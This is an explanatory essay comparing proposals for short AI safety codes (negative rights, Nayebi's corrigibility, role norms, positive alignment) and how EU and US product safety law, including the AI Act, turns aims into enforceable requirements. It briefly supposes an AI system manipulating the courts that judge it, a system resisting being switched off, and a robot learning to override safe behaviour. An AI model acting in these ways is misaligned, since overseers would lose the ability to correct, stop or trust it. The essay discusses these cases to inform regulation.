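Researchers have proposed different ways to draft a short list of AI safety rules that people could agree on. Some would take the rules from human rights law, while others would negotiate separate rules for each job an AI system does. A mathematical argument also supports keeping the list short, whatever is on it. Critics reply that avoiding a list of harms is too modest an aim.

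A minimal set of rules for AI can include rules for a system's conduct and rules for its maker. For robot arms that work beside people, for example, the force limit applies to the arm, and the installer must measure the force before delivery. A code needs both kinds of rules because only people and organizations can be fined.

### Negative human rights

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) assume that AI systems acting on their own in new situations will need general principles, because a system with only narrow instructions may follow them in ways nobody wanted. A robot told to keep a house clean, for example, could kill the inhabitants or refuse to let them in. Bajgar and Horenovsky also assume that preventing such harm worldwide will require binding law, which countries will accept only if it rests on values they already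 share. The principles therefore have to be general and widely accepted, yet precise enough for engineers to use.

Bajgar and Horenovsky propose basing the rules on negative rights, which are rights not to be harmed. As a negative right, the right to life forbids killing. They leave out positive rights, such as a right to education, because providing them is naturally the state's job, and they see no reason why every AI system should have to supply health care or pensions.

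They expect an international treaty to settle the exact list of rights, but say it would almost certainly include life, security of the person, property and freedom from torture. For a longer list, they point to the negative rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. Governments could add others as agreement grew, such as the right not to be lied to by AI systems, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested. A health and safety code would be narrower because it would leave out property.

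Bajgar and Horenovsky argue against trying to teach AI systems the whole of human values, because these differ too much within and between countries and nobody has managed to define them precisely. A treaty on rights needs agreement only on results. They believe an overlapping consensus on some basic protections already exists, because practically every country protects life, bodily integrity and property to some extent, and has courts and police to enforce those protections. Criminal law has provided much of this protection for centuries. They would still write general rights into the treaty instead of copying criminal statutes, because a detailed statute may not fit a situation that its drafters never imagined.

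Bajgar and Horenovsky cite the chapter on citizens' rights in China's constitution, the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, and the American Convention on Human Rights as evidence that human rights are recognized beyond the West. These documents show that governments have endorsed such rights in writing, which is weaker evidence than a record of respecting them. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that countries may not fully agree on citizens' rights against the state, but they expect agreement about AI to be easier because even an authoritarian government does not want dangerous machines violating rights in its streets.

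Broad agreement is plausible on rules against delivery robots running people over, but much less plausible on rules against a surveillance system that a government has bought to watch its critics, since the government wants that system to work. Bajgar and Horenovsky exclude military and security uses from their proposal. The consensus they describe is therefore strongest on accidents and on harm by private companies.

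### From a right to a test

Like "do no harm", a right to security of the person can't be tested until somebody decides what violates it. Bajgar and Horenovsky propose leaving that decision to a system of courts and expert commissions. An AI system's behaviour would comply with human rights if these bodies would judge that it does. Because they cannot review every action in advance, the AI system would learn to predict their decisions and drop any plan they would probably condemn. It could learn from legislation, human feedback and past cases, including more than 60,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.

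No plan is entirely free of risk, so a system that refused to take any would never act. Bajgar and Horenovsky would instead block plans above a very low threshold of risk and discourage the rest in proportion to the danger. They suggest doing this with a penalty. Suppose an AI system receives a numerical reward for doing its task, and *R*max is the most it can earn. The penalty for violating a right is then:

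*R*max / *p*

They describe *p* as the probability with which the system should respect the right, but the formula works as intended only if *p* is the highest tolerable probability of a violation. For example, if a household robot can earn at most 100 points and people will tolerate at most a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury, the penalty for an injury is 100 million points. A plan with a two-in-a-million chance of injury has an expected loss of 200 points, which is more than the robot can earn. A plan with a one-in-two-million chance has an expected loss of 50 points, so the robot would follow it only if the task were worth more than 50 points.

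The formula requires the reward to have a maximum. Bajgar and Horenovsky give the example of an AI system told to maximise the number of its owner's happy descendants, which has no natural upper limit. People must also choose *p* and decide how much worse a death is than a lost finger.

An inspector would find this kind of rule much harder to check than the force limits for robots, because they could measure how hard an arm presses on a hand but would have no instrument for checking whether an AI system has correctly predicted a court's opinion. Bajgar and Horenovsky want more specific regulations and technical standards wherever engineers learn which measures work. Until those exist, negative rights provide the headings of a code and a way to settle disputes about it.

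The proposal also covers manufacturers and operators. Each country would hold them to the treaty through its own laws, perhaps in specialised courts, and an international agency could monitor risks and settle disputes between governments. Private companies would supply training data, safety software and audits under government supervision. Governments could start on some of this soon, because they can hold companies liable for injuries without needing machines that understand human rights.

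### Conflicts, inaction and unpredictable effects

Rights often conflict, as when a newspaper's freedom of speech clashes with a politician's privacy. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that nobody can say in advance which should prevail, but they hope AI systems could learn to weigh the two in each case, as courts do. Under international law, a few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute and may not be weighed against other interests. Weighing the other rights brings back Maritain's worry that people with identical lists of rights would rank them differently.

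Bajgar and Horenovsky would leave national and regional bodies some room to differ. They add that a cautious AI could avoid anything that any court in the system might condemn. This works well for physical injury, where avoiding harm to one person seldom harms another, but less well for speech. An automated filter that deleted every post some court might consider an invasion of privacy would also delete many posts that people had every right to publish.

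Under one proposal, an AI system that is unsure whether a plan is permissible should use a method people have already approved, ask a human for help, or do nothing if that is safe. The last condition matters because a driverless car cannot safely stop in the fast lane of a motorway. Negative rights, which protect people from interference, give little protection when the harm comes from doing nothing. A household robot that watches its owner collapse and does not call an ambulance has not interfered with anyone, but most people would still consider it a dangerous product, particularly if the maker had sold it as a carer.

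Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that their proposal gives only limited protection against harms that are too indirect to predict, such as the effects of social media recommendation systems on society. An AI system could also learn to influence the people who judge it instead of behaving well, which they call one of the main open challenges. They suggest letting the commissions reopen old decisions once they have better tools, so that a system could not rely on a deception lasting. They also warn that governments may weaken the list of rights during negotiations, or sign the treaty and then ignore parts of it.

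### The cost of agreeing on a long list

Bajgar and Horenovsky want a short list because countries are more likely to accept one. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a mathematical reason for keeping the list short in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026). In the argument, which he first circulated in 2025, he treats alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) as a problem of communication.

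Imagine a group of people and AI systems who have to assess a chatbot against several objectives, such as honesty and avoiding injury. For each objective there is a score between 0 and 1, which depends on the situation the chatbot is in. The members of the group start with different beliefs about the situation, so they expect different scores. They exchange messages and revise their beliefs until their expectations are close enough. The argument uses four symbols:

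- *M* is the number of objectives.
- *N* is the number of agents, counting both people and AI systems.
- *ε* (epsilon) is the largest gap allowed between any two agents' expected scores. If one agent expects 0.80 for honesty and another expects 0.84, they agree when *ε* is 0.05 but not when it is 0.01.
- *δ* (delta) is the acceptable probability of failure. The agents must come within *ε* of each other on every objective with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

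Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of communication requires the agents to exchange at least this many bits (units of information equal to one yes-or-no answer):

Ω(*M* *N*² log(1/*ε*))

Ω (omega) means "at least some fixed, unspecified multiple of". *δ* is part of the definition of agreement but does not appear in this bound.

As a rough explanation of the formula, the communication needed grows in proportion to *M* because, in the worst case, the objectives are unrelated and settling one does not help with the next. Every pair of agents must also agree, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of *N*. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Halving the permitted gap adds about one bit to what the agents must tell each other about each score.

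The table below gives *M* *N*² log(1/*ε*) for a short list and a long one, with logarithms in base 2. Only the ratios in the last column are meaningful, because the fixed multiple is unknown.

| | *M* | *N* | *ε* | Result | Compared with the short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 5 | 10 | 0.1 | 1,661 | – |
| Long list | 500 | 10 | 0.1 | 166,096 | 100 times |
| Short list, twice as many agents | 5 | 20 | 0.1 | 6,644 | 4 times |
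| Short list, closer agreement | 5 | 10 | 0.01 | 3,322 | 2 times |

### What the result means for a short code

Nayebi's proof supports short codes because it shows that, in the worst case, agreeing on a longer list takes more communication, even for agents who are honest, perfectly rational and able to compute anything instantly. Real negotiators also get tired and sometimes bluff, which makes agreement harder.

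But a list of 500 objectives is possible. A hundred times a small amount of communication may still be small, especially for computers. Nayebi's conclusion that nobody can encode "all human values" applies to much longer lists, such as one with a separate objective for every possible state of the world.

The number of parties can matter more than the length of the list. Going from ten negotiators to the 193 member states of the United Nations multiplies the bound by about 372. Nayebi plays down this factor in *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a summary of the work for a general audience, because AI systems need to agree with people but not necessarily with each other. That reasoning does not apply to countries negotiating a shared code, which do have to agree with each other.

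A list can also look shorter than it is. Nayebi proves a stronger bound for agents who revise their beliefs gradually and begin by working towards a common starting point:

Ω(*M* *N*² [*Dν* + log(1/*ε*)])

Here *D* is the smallest number of situations that any objective on the list has to cover, and *ν* measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. "Never harm anyone" is one objective, but it covers an enormous number of situations. If ten agents with *ν* at 0.5 and *ε* at 0.1 try to agree, the formula gives a result more than a hundred times larger for one broad objective covering a million situations than for 500 narrow objectives covering ten situations each. Drafters therefore gain little by replacing many specific rules with one sweeping principle.

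The number of situations also affects testing. AI systems and people with limited time learn from samples, so they can easily miss a rare but dangerous case. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating tests on the situations where a failure would be most serious, instead of covering everything equally. For example, a company could test a medical chatbot much more heavily on drug doses than on small talk.

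The argument's greatest limitation, for a code meant to win agreement among people with different values, is that it covers only disagreements about facts. Nayebi's agents all use the same scoring rule for each objective and differ only in what they believe about the situation. The argument therefore doesn't apply to two people who know all the facts about alcohol and still disagree about whether to ban it. The bound is also a worst case, so people who already agree that nobody should sell poisoned milk may need very little discussion, but the theorem does not show which subjects are like that.

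Nayebi says a key open question is which small set of values people could agree on that would also make AI safe. Nayebi's candidate is corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. It consists of five objectives in strict order of priority: waiting for human approval, protecting the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and trying to do the task well.

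Nayebi thinks almost everyone could accept such a list without agreeing on ethics. Almost everyone probably could agree that someone should be able to switch off a dangerous machine. People would disagree more about who should have that power, which a company, a government and a user might each claim. The five objectives also do not mention injury. If the person in charge approves a harmful action, only the objective about large or irreversible effects could prevent it.

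### Different rules for different jobs

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that each AI system should follow norms that suit its role in society, and that everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate them. A tutoring program and a program that schedules hospital operations would then have different rules, so a single list for every AI system may be the wrong aim.

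Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly argue against the idea that AI systems should satisfy people's combined preferences. The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known defence of this idea in 1955. He proved that if individuals and society all follow certain rules of rational choice, and society prefers one option to another whenever every individual does, then society's preferences must be a weighted sum of the individuals' preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people's preferences are complete or comparable enough to be added up this way. They also point out that adding up opinions can be unjust. If most of the people who rate a chatbot's answers do not notice antisemitic remarks, training on their ratings will produce a chatbot that makes such remarks.

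They also suggest that companies could choose raters from the groups most at risk, or give the most weight to whoever objects most strongly. In another example, published authors could veto a system that writes stories copied from their work, even if most users enjoy it. A safety code could likewise give wheelchair users a larger say in the rules for delivery robots on pavements.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think it is politically unrealistic to expect any company to build an AI system that serves all of humanity impartially, because companies answer to investors and to the laws of their own countries. A system powerful enough to serve everyone would also risk imposing its creators' values on everyone else. Having many systems, each with its own norms, would leave people free to use AI for different purposes.

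One proposal is that a general assistant should act as a good human assistant would. It would not pretend to be certain about what a person wants, and it would leave hard personal choices to that person. It would not manipulate people's values. If someone asked it to hurt another person, it might refuse, and if the request came out of anger, it might try to talk them out of it. These norms go further than negative rights, but a code would still have to specify when the assistant should refuse and when it should try to dissuade someone.

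The paper draws some support for its view from how companies already train AI systems. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model to produce the kind they favour. The raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so they are assessing how an assistant should behave rather than what they personally want. This shows that companies can train a system to follow norms for a role, but not that anyone outside the company had a say in choosing those norms.

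Rules for one job need fewer objectives and cover fewer situations, which is an advantage given Nayebi's result. A coding assistant, for example, seldom needs a view on euthanasia. But people would have to negotiate a new list for each role, and a general chatbot can act as a tutor, a nurse and a friend in the same evening. Cultures also differ more over what makes a good nurse or friend than over what counts as a broken bone. A common set of rules against injury could apply to every role, with negotiated norms added for particular ones.

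### Is avoiding harm enough?

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) compares current AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on mental illness and had much less to offer on what makes a life go well. Researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the paper, which argues for AI systems that remain safe and also actively help people and the natural world to flourish. Flourishing here includes health, purpose, good character and close relationships, and users and communities decide for themselves what it involves.

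They call the existing approach a floor without a ceiling, because a chatbot can obey every prohibition and still flatter its users, hold their attention for hours, or answer so quickly that they never learn to think a problem through. They compare AI systems to doctors, who promote health as well as prevent disease. They also think that listing harms one by one will become harder as AI systems do more things, and that a system with good aims might behave well in situations no list covers. Their evidence for this is mostly an analogy to positive psychology, whose methods have reduced psychiatric symptoms in people. Researchers would need separate experiments to learn whether training an AI system towards good aims prevents harm in the same way.

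Laukkonen and colleagues also argue that safety rules contain unacknowledged values. AI companies train their models to refuse to help build a bomb, and few people object. The same models may help a farmer run a factory farm more efficiently, although many people think factory farming is seriously wrong. Drafters who limit a code to human injury are also making a value judgment, and they should be open about it.

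Still, the paper concedes most of the case for short codes. It says that people can broadly agree on what counts as success in preventing harm, and that it is easier to specify what an AI system should not do than to define flourishing. It reports that models' refusal rate for harmful requests has risen from almost zero to more than 97%. By contrast, it describes deep disagreement about the good life among Aristotle, Confucian thinkers, Buddhists and existentialists. It warns that an AI system with hidden ideas about how people should live could become paternalistic, and argues that users should be able to choose how much guidance they receive.

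Given that freedom of choice, a government could require all AI products to protect people from injury and let people choose whether they also want a chatbot that encourages them to study, pray or exercise more. In the same way, a law can require every kettle to switch itself off and let buyers decide whether they also want one that makes better tea.

This division answers only part of the complaint. If a chatbot gradually makes a lonely user more isolated and depressed, it has harmed the user even though no single answer broke a rule. A test of single answers cannot detect that harm. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that most tests of flourishing also assess one question and answer at a time, and they call for studies that follow users' mood, loneliness and independence over longer periods. A safety code could require companies to run similar studies without adopting any theory of the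 good life.

### Which harms each proposal covers

The table below applies the proposals to five possible harms. The corrigibility column refers to Nayebi's five objectives because the theorem does not cover any particular harm.

| Harm | Negative rights | Corrigibility | Role norms | Positive alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot breaks a bystander's arm | Covered by security of the person | Covered only indirectly, by approval and low impact | Covered if the norms for that robot include it | Covered, since the system must be safe |
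| A robot carer does not call an ambulance | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered if people agree that a carer must do so | Covered in principle, as support for health |
| A chatbot makes a user dependent on it | Uncertain; may need a new right | Mostly not covered, unless the chatbot lies | Covered where it manipulates the user | A central concern |
| A system resists being switched off | Covered only if this endangers someone's rights | Covered directly | Depends on the agreed norms | Covered, since people must stay in control |
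| A government uses AI to spy on its critics | Set aside with other security uses | Not covered; the system defers to whoever controls it | Depends on who takes part in the negotiation | Partly covered, since privacy is among the safety concerns it keeps |

Proposals that cover more harms generally require more agreement. Everyone can recognise a broken arm, but deciding when a friendship with a chatbot has become unhealthy requires some view of what a healthy one looks like. Negative rights and corrigibility avoid much of that argument, but they don't cover harm caused by inaction, such as when a robot carer does nothing and its owner may die as a result.

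Rules for makers could fill part of this gap before people agree on how an AI system should behave. A law could require the company that sells the robot as a carer to test whether it calls for help, record deaths and injuries among its customers, and fix or withdraw a model that fails. The company would have these duties because it sold the robot, even if philosophers never agreed on whether a machine can have a duty to rescue anyone.

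## How product safety law turns shared aims into enforceable requirements

Governments that want robot carers to be safe have to tell manufacturers what safety requires and then check that they comply. The European Union (EU) writes broad aims into law and leaves most of the technical detail to engineers. The United States depends more on voluntary standards, and on lawsuits after somebody gets hurt. Both systems developed around physical goods, and regulators and courts are now applying them to software.

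### From a broad aim to a recall

A European product safety law starts with essential requirements, which are broad safety aims. For example, the parts of a toy for children under three must be too big for a child to swallow or inhale. A toymaker can't test for that without knowing the minimum size, so engineers and industry representatives write a technical standard that gives a measurement. The European toy standard describes a cylinder 31.7 millimetres wide that represents a small child's throat. If a part fits completely inside the cylinder, the toy fails.

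Standards are voluntary, but manufacturers have a strong reason to follow them. Harmonised standards are those that the European Commission, the EU's executive, requests to support a law. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption of conformity leaves public authorities to prove that a product does not comply. A toymaker may use another method, but then cannot rely on the presumption and must show that the toy is safe.

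Before selling the product, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves. For some of the more dangerous ones, an independent organisation called a notified body has to examine the design or the manufacturer's quality system. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement and does not always mean that an outsider has checked anything.

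National market surveillance authorities inspect and test products already on sale. If they find a dangerous one, they can order the company to fix it, withdraw it from the supply chain, or recall it from the people who have it.

### Why the New Approach made agreement easier

The EU's predecessor, the European Economic Community, originally wrote technical details into its laws. National ministers had to agree unanimously on dimensions, materials and test methods, so one government could hold up a law to protect its manufacturers' designs. Some negotiations lasted so long that the technology had changed by the time they ended.

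In 1985 the ministers adopted a different method, called the New Approach. According to the European Commission, it restricts legislation to essential requirements and leaves technical details to European standards. Two ministers who could not agree on the design of a machine guard could still agree that machines must not crush their operators' hands. Neither had to give up a national design, because manufacturers could use any design that achieved the aim. In return, each country had to let in products that complied, and its own exporters wanted other countries to do the same.

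The ministers agreed on vague wording, as Sunstein says legislators often do, but the New Approach included a procedure for writing the specifics. Until a standards body has written them, each manufacturer has to justify its own design, so industry has a reason to get the standard finished.

The New Approach was only one reason for what followed. From 1987, a new treaty let ministers pass most of these laws by a qualified majority, so a single country could no longer block them. The countries also shared a court and wanted a common market. Countries negotiating a worldwide AI code could copy the essential requirements fairly easily, but without such a court they would find it harder to trust one another's inspections.

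### A robot that stops for people

A mobile warehouse robot is a good test of this system. It carries boxes at walking pace and uses software trained on thousands of images to recognise people and stop for them. From 20 January 2027, its manufacturer will have to comply with the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive.

The manufacturer begins with a risk assessment. It must define how people will use the robot, including any misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as workers riding on it or jumping in front of it to make it stop. It then identifies the hazards, such as a falling box, a crushed foot or a person pinned against a shelf. For each hazard, it estimates how severe and how likely an injury would be and decides whether to reduce the risk. If the software will keep learning after sale, the assessment must also cover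 hazards that could foreseeably arise from what it learns.

The regulation sets an order for reducing these risks. The manufacturer must first try to design the hazard out, for example by making the robot lighter and slower. Protective measures such as the person detector come next. Warnings and training are for whatever risk remains. A manufacturer cannot rely on a warning alone if a safer design is possible.

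The requirements themselves are in an annex to the regulation. The table below applies the most relevant ones to the robot.

| Essential requirement | What it means for the robot |
|---|---|
| Moving parts must not cause accidents through contact | The detector must recognise people early enough for the robot to stop |
| Faults and logic errors must not create hazardous situations | If a camera fails, the robot must stop or slow down safely |
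| The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | It may not find a short cut through the staff canteen |
| Nobody, including the machine, may change settings in a way that could create a hazard | It may not learn to keep moving because people usually step aside |
| People must be able to correct the machine at all times | The manufacturer cannot sell a detector that nobody can adjust |
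| An emergency stop must work in every operating mode, as a backup to other protection | A worker can stop the robot even if the detector sees nobody |
| The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software | An inspector can find out whether someone tampered with the detector |
| The machine must be able to record safety-related decisions, and the data must last a year | After an accident, investigators can check what the detector registered |
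| Design must minimise operators' physical and psychological stress | The robot might signal before it turns, so that people know what it will do |

The row on correction resembles part of Nayebi's corrigibility, although the regulation requires correction only to keep the machine safe. The last row goes further than the robot contact limits, which do not cover fear. But the regulation gives no way to measure stress, so an inspector would find this requirement much harder to enforce than a limit on force.

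The requirements are mandatory, but if current technology makes one impossible to meet fully, the manufacturer must come as close as it can. This exception makes the list easier for industry to accept, but it also lets a manufacturer argue after an accident that it could not have fully met a requirement.

### From the requirement to a measurement

"Early enough to stop" becomes a distance once the engineer knows the robot's speed *v*, its reaction time *t* and its braking rate *a*. The distance it travels before stopping is:

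*d* = *v* *t* + *v*² / 2*a*

Suppose the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to recognise a person and slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. It travels 0.45 metres before braking and 0.75 metres while braking, a total of 1.2 metres in 1.3 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that machinery standards commonly assume, covers about 2.1 metres in the same time. The detector therefore has to recognise that person at least 3.3 metres away. A software update that made recognition 0.2 seconds slower would add about 60 centimetres to that distance.

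The engineer also has to know what counts as a person. The international standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, uses two test objects to represent people. One is a cylinder 20 centimetres thick and 60 centimetres long, which lies across the robot's path like a body on the floor. The other stands upright like a lower leg, 7 centimetres thick and 40 centimetres tall.

Test objects such as cylinders suit a laser scanner, which reacts to anything solid in its way. A detector that has learned to recognise people might ignore a cylinder and still detect every worker. It might also detect the cylinder but miss someone crouching in dark clothes or using a wheelchair. A standard for learned software would need to specify tests with varied people, postures and lighting, and its drafters would have to decide whom to include. They would also have to set how often the detector may fail,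 which depends on how much risk is acceptable.

Who checks the result depends on how the software learns. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of machine-learning safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This clearly covers a detector that goes on learning in the warehouse. The regulation doesn't define the phrase, so it is less clear whether it covers a detector that the manufacturer trains and then stops from learning further before sale. If it doesn't, a supplier that sells the detector as a separate safety device may assess it without an outside body, provided that the supplier follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements.

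EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists the possible procedures, which range from internal control by the manufacturer to examination of a sample machine or approval of the company's whole quality system. The regulation requires outside assessment only for products that pose a serious risk and have a further problem, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk. Person detectors built with machine learning have both of these problems, so there is a good case for outside assessment even when the software has stopped learning.

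### Health, safety and fundamental rights in one law

The EU's AI Act uses the same system to make providers of high-risk AI systems reduce risks to people's fundamental rights as well as to their health and safety. Providers must manage risks throughout an AI system's life, check their data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity.

Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that an AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that certain EU safety laws already cover, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Or its use may be on a separate list, which includes hiring, education, policing and border control. Providers can assess most systems on that list themselves, including programs that rank job applicants, and these systems will then carry the CE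 mark, which is also used on products such as toys.

Legal scholars have criticised this combination since the Commission proposed it in 2021. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would do much of the real rule-making. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit later argued that the methods of product safety law are poorly suited to protecting these rights.

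One difficulty is that whether an action violates someone's rights often depends on the reasons for it. Suppose a hiring program prefers applicants who can lift 25 kilograms, and so recommends fewer women. This may be lawful for a job moving furniture and unlawful for a job answering telephones. A court has to decide whether the employer had a legitimate aim and whether the lifting requirement was necessary to achieve it. In contrast, the cylinder used to check toys for choking hazards gives the same result no matter who sells the toy or why.

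Product safety law also accepts that some risk will remain. A robot manufacturer can say that its detector misses very few people and that no practical design does better. But a company whose program discriminates against an applicant can't defend itself by saying that the program treated most others fairly. The program's provider may also know little about how customers will use it, although that use often determines whether it violates anyone's rights.

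Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it adds to existing laws on discrimination and data protection without replacing them. Some organisations that use high-risk systems, including public bodies, must also do their own assessment of the effects on people's rights. Logs and technical files could give a rejected applicant's lawyer evidence that would otherwise not exist. This is a good defence of the record-keeping duties, but it doesn't show that a conformity assessment can establish whether a system respects rights. A health and safety code avoids most of the problem by leaving discrimination to other laws.

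The separation is not always complete. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. It cites people's dignity and privacy, as well as lasting psychological harm, as reasons for the ban. The ban borrows a method from product safety. A provider can break the rule without intending such images if its system can reproducibly generate them, this was reasonably foreseeable, and the provider had no adequate safeguards. People who care most about dignity and people who care most about mental health can therefore support the same test.

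### Where the AI Act stands in December 2026

The ban on these images took effect on 2 December 2026, but the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed the duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and it moved the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Its recitals give missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are not ready.

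The standards are very late. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to deliver them by April 2025. The organisations missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). When the researchers updated it in October 2026, one harmonised standard was out and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It directs their developers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

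The only finished standard is EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a set of requirements for AI providers' quality management systems, which cover how a company organises its work. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that the standard took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. Product-level matters on the Commission's list, including accuracy, robustness and human oversight, still have no harmonised standard, so AI providers have no equivalent under the AI Act to the toymaker's cylinder.

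The Omnibus also changed the rules for the warehouse robot. The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act would both have applied in full to its detector. To avoid this overlap, lawmakers took machinery out of most of the AI Act and told the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates Siemens chair’s appointment as AI envoy* reports that Siemens, which makes industrial equipment, was among the main supporters of the change.

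The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so the robot's person detector clearly has one. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance has no safety function. An example is a program that only chooses the quickest route through the warehouse.

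### Private standards bodies and public values

Critics of this system object that committees in private organisations make value choices for the public, even though voters can't remove the committee members. The committee behind the robot contact limits made such a choice when it decided how much pressure to allow. Committees working on AI standards will have to decide how accurate a system must be, and perhaps whether it may be less accurate for some groups of people than for others.

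Even a definition can contain such a choice. The Commission considered whether companies could use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management, to comply with the AI Act. It decided against this, partly because the two texts define "risk" differently. In the standard, risk means uncertainty that affects an organisation's objectives, while in the AI Act it concerns harm to people, so a company could manage the first kind of risk well and still injure its customers.

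Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that a few large companies dominate the AI standards committee and that the public cannot see who its members work for. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) answered that transparency is a key principle of standards organisations and part of their code of conduct. The group then took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave. In a letter about the inquiry, the Ombudsman called the issues significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights.

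In its reply to the inquiry, the European Commission listed several safeguards. Its officials attend the committee's meetings and reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. The Commission checks each finished standard against criteria that include clear wording and reproducible tests before citing it. The European Parliament and member states can object to a standard even after it is cited. Consumer groups and trade unions take part with EU funding, and anybody can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. The Commission argued that industry has a central role because the work requires technical expertise and companies are the main users of standards.

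In response to the charge of domination, the Commission cited a questionnaire according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. It also admitted that it had no official statistics and that the members' list does not show their professional affiliations. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check either side's account. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), experts from the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the first standard from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements.

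These safeguards can catch a standard that falls short of the law, but they are less useful when the law can be met in several ways, as essential requirements usually can. The Commission acknowledges that it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content of a standard that satisfies the legal requirements. If a committee chooses the less protective of two acceptable limits, there may be no ground for rejecting the standard.

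Legislators would do better to settle only the most disputed choices, such as whom a detector must protect equally well, and leave the measurements to engineers. If Parliament made every such choice itself, the delays of the years before 1985 would return. Publishing the committees' minutes would also help by showing which limits the members rejected and why. The Commission has refused to disclose preparatory documents, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

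### The American route

American law usually requires less from a manufacturer before sale. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 created the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency that can set mandatory standards for household and recreational goods. The agency may set a standard only where it is reasonably necessary to prevent or reduce an "unreasonable risk of injury".

Courts have interpreted this phrase to mean that the agency must weigh the severity of an injury, multiplied by its likelihood, against the burden the rule would place on manufacturers and consumers. In 1980 a federal appeals court applied this test to a lawnmower standard. The agency estimated that mower blades injured about 77,000 people a year, and its standard required blades to stop within three seconds of the user letting go of the handle. The court upheld that requirement but struck down part of a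 test meant to keep feet away from the blade, because the agency had too little evidence that this part was necessary.

Congress made mandatory rules harder to adopt in 1981. The agency must now rely on a voluntary standard if that standard would adequately reduce the risk and most of the industry is likely to follow it. Otherwise, before adopting a rule, the agency must find that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs and that no less burdensome rule would adequately reduce the risk. Children's products are an exception to this lighter American approach. Since a 2008 reform, their makers have needed independent laboratory tests for many hazards. American and European regulators check small toy parts with cylinders of practically the same size, so the two systems can set the same numerical limit through different procedures.

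This agency would not regulate the warehouse robot, because it is not a consumer product. American workplace safety law puts the main duty on the employer, who must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. Industry has written a voluntary standard for industrial mobile robots, but the manufacturer does not need federal approval or have to make a declaration like the one required for the CE mark. An injured worker's lawyer could still use the standard in court to argue that a safer design was available.

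That threat of a lawsuit serves much of the purpose that conformity assessment serves in European law. Under product liability law, which differs from state to state, an injured person can usually sue over a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or a missing warning. Such lawsuits have some of the advantages that Sunstein sees in deciding particular cases, because a judge and jury can decide that one robot was defective without settling how safe all robots should be. But somebody has to be injured first, and many cases end in a private settlement that leaves other manufacturers without a clear rule.

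### When a chatbot counts as a product

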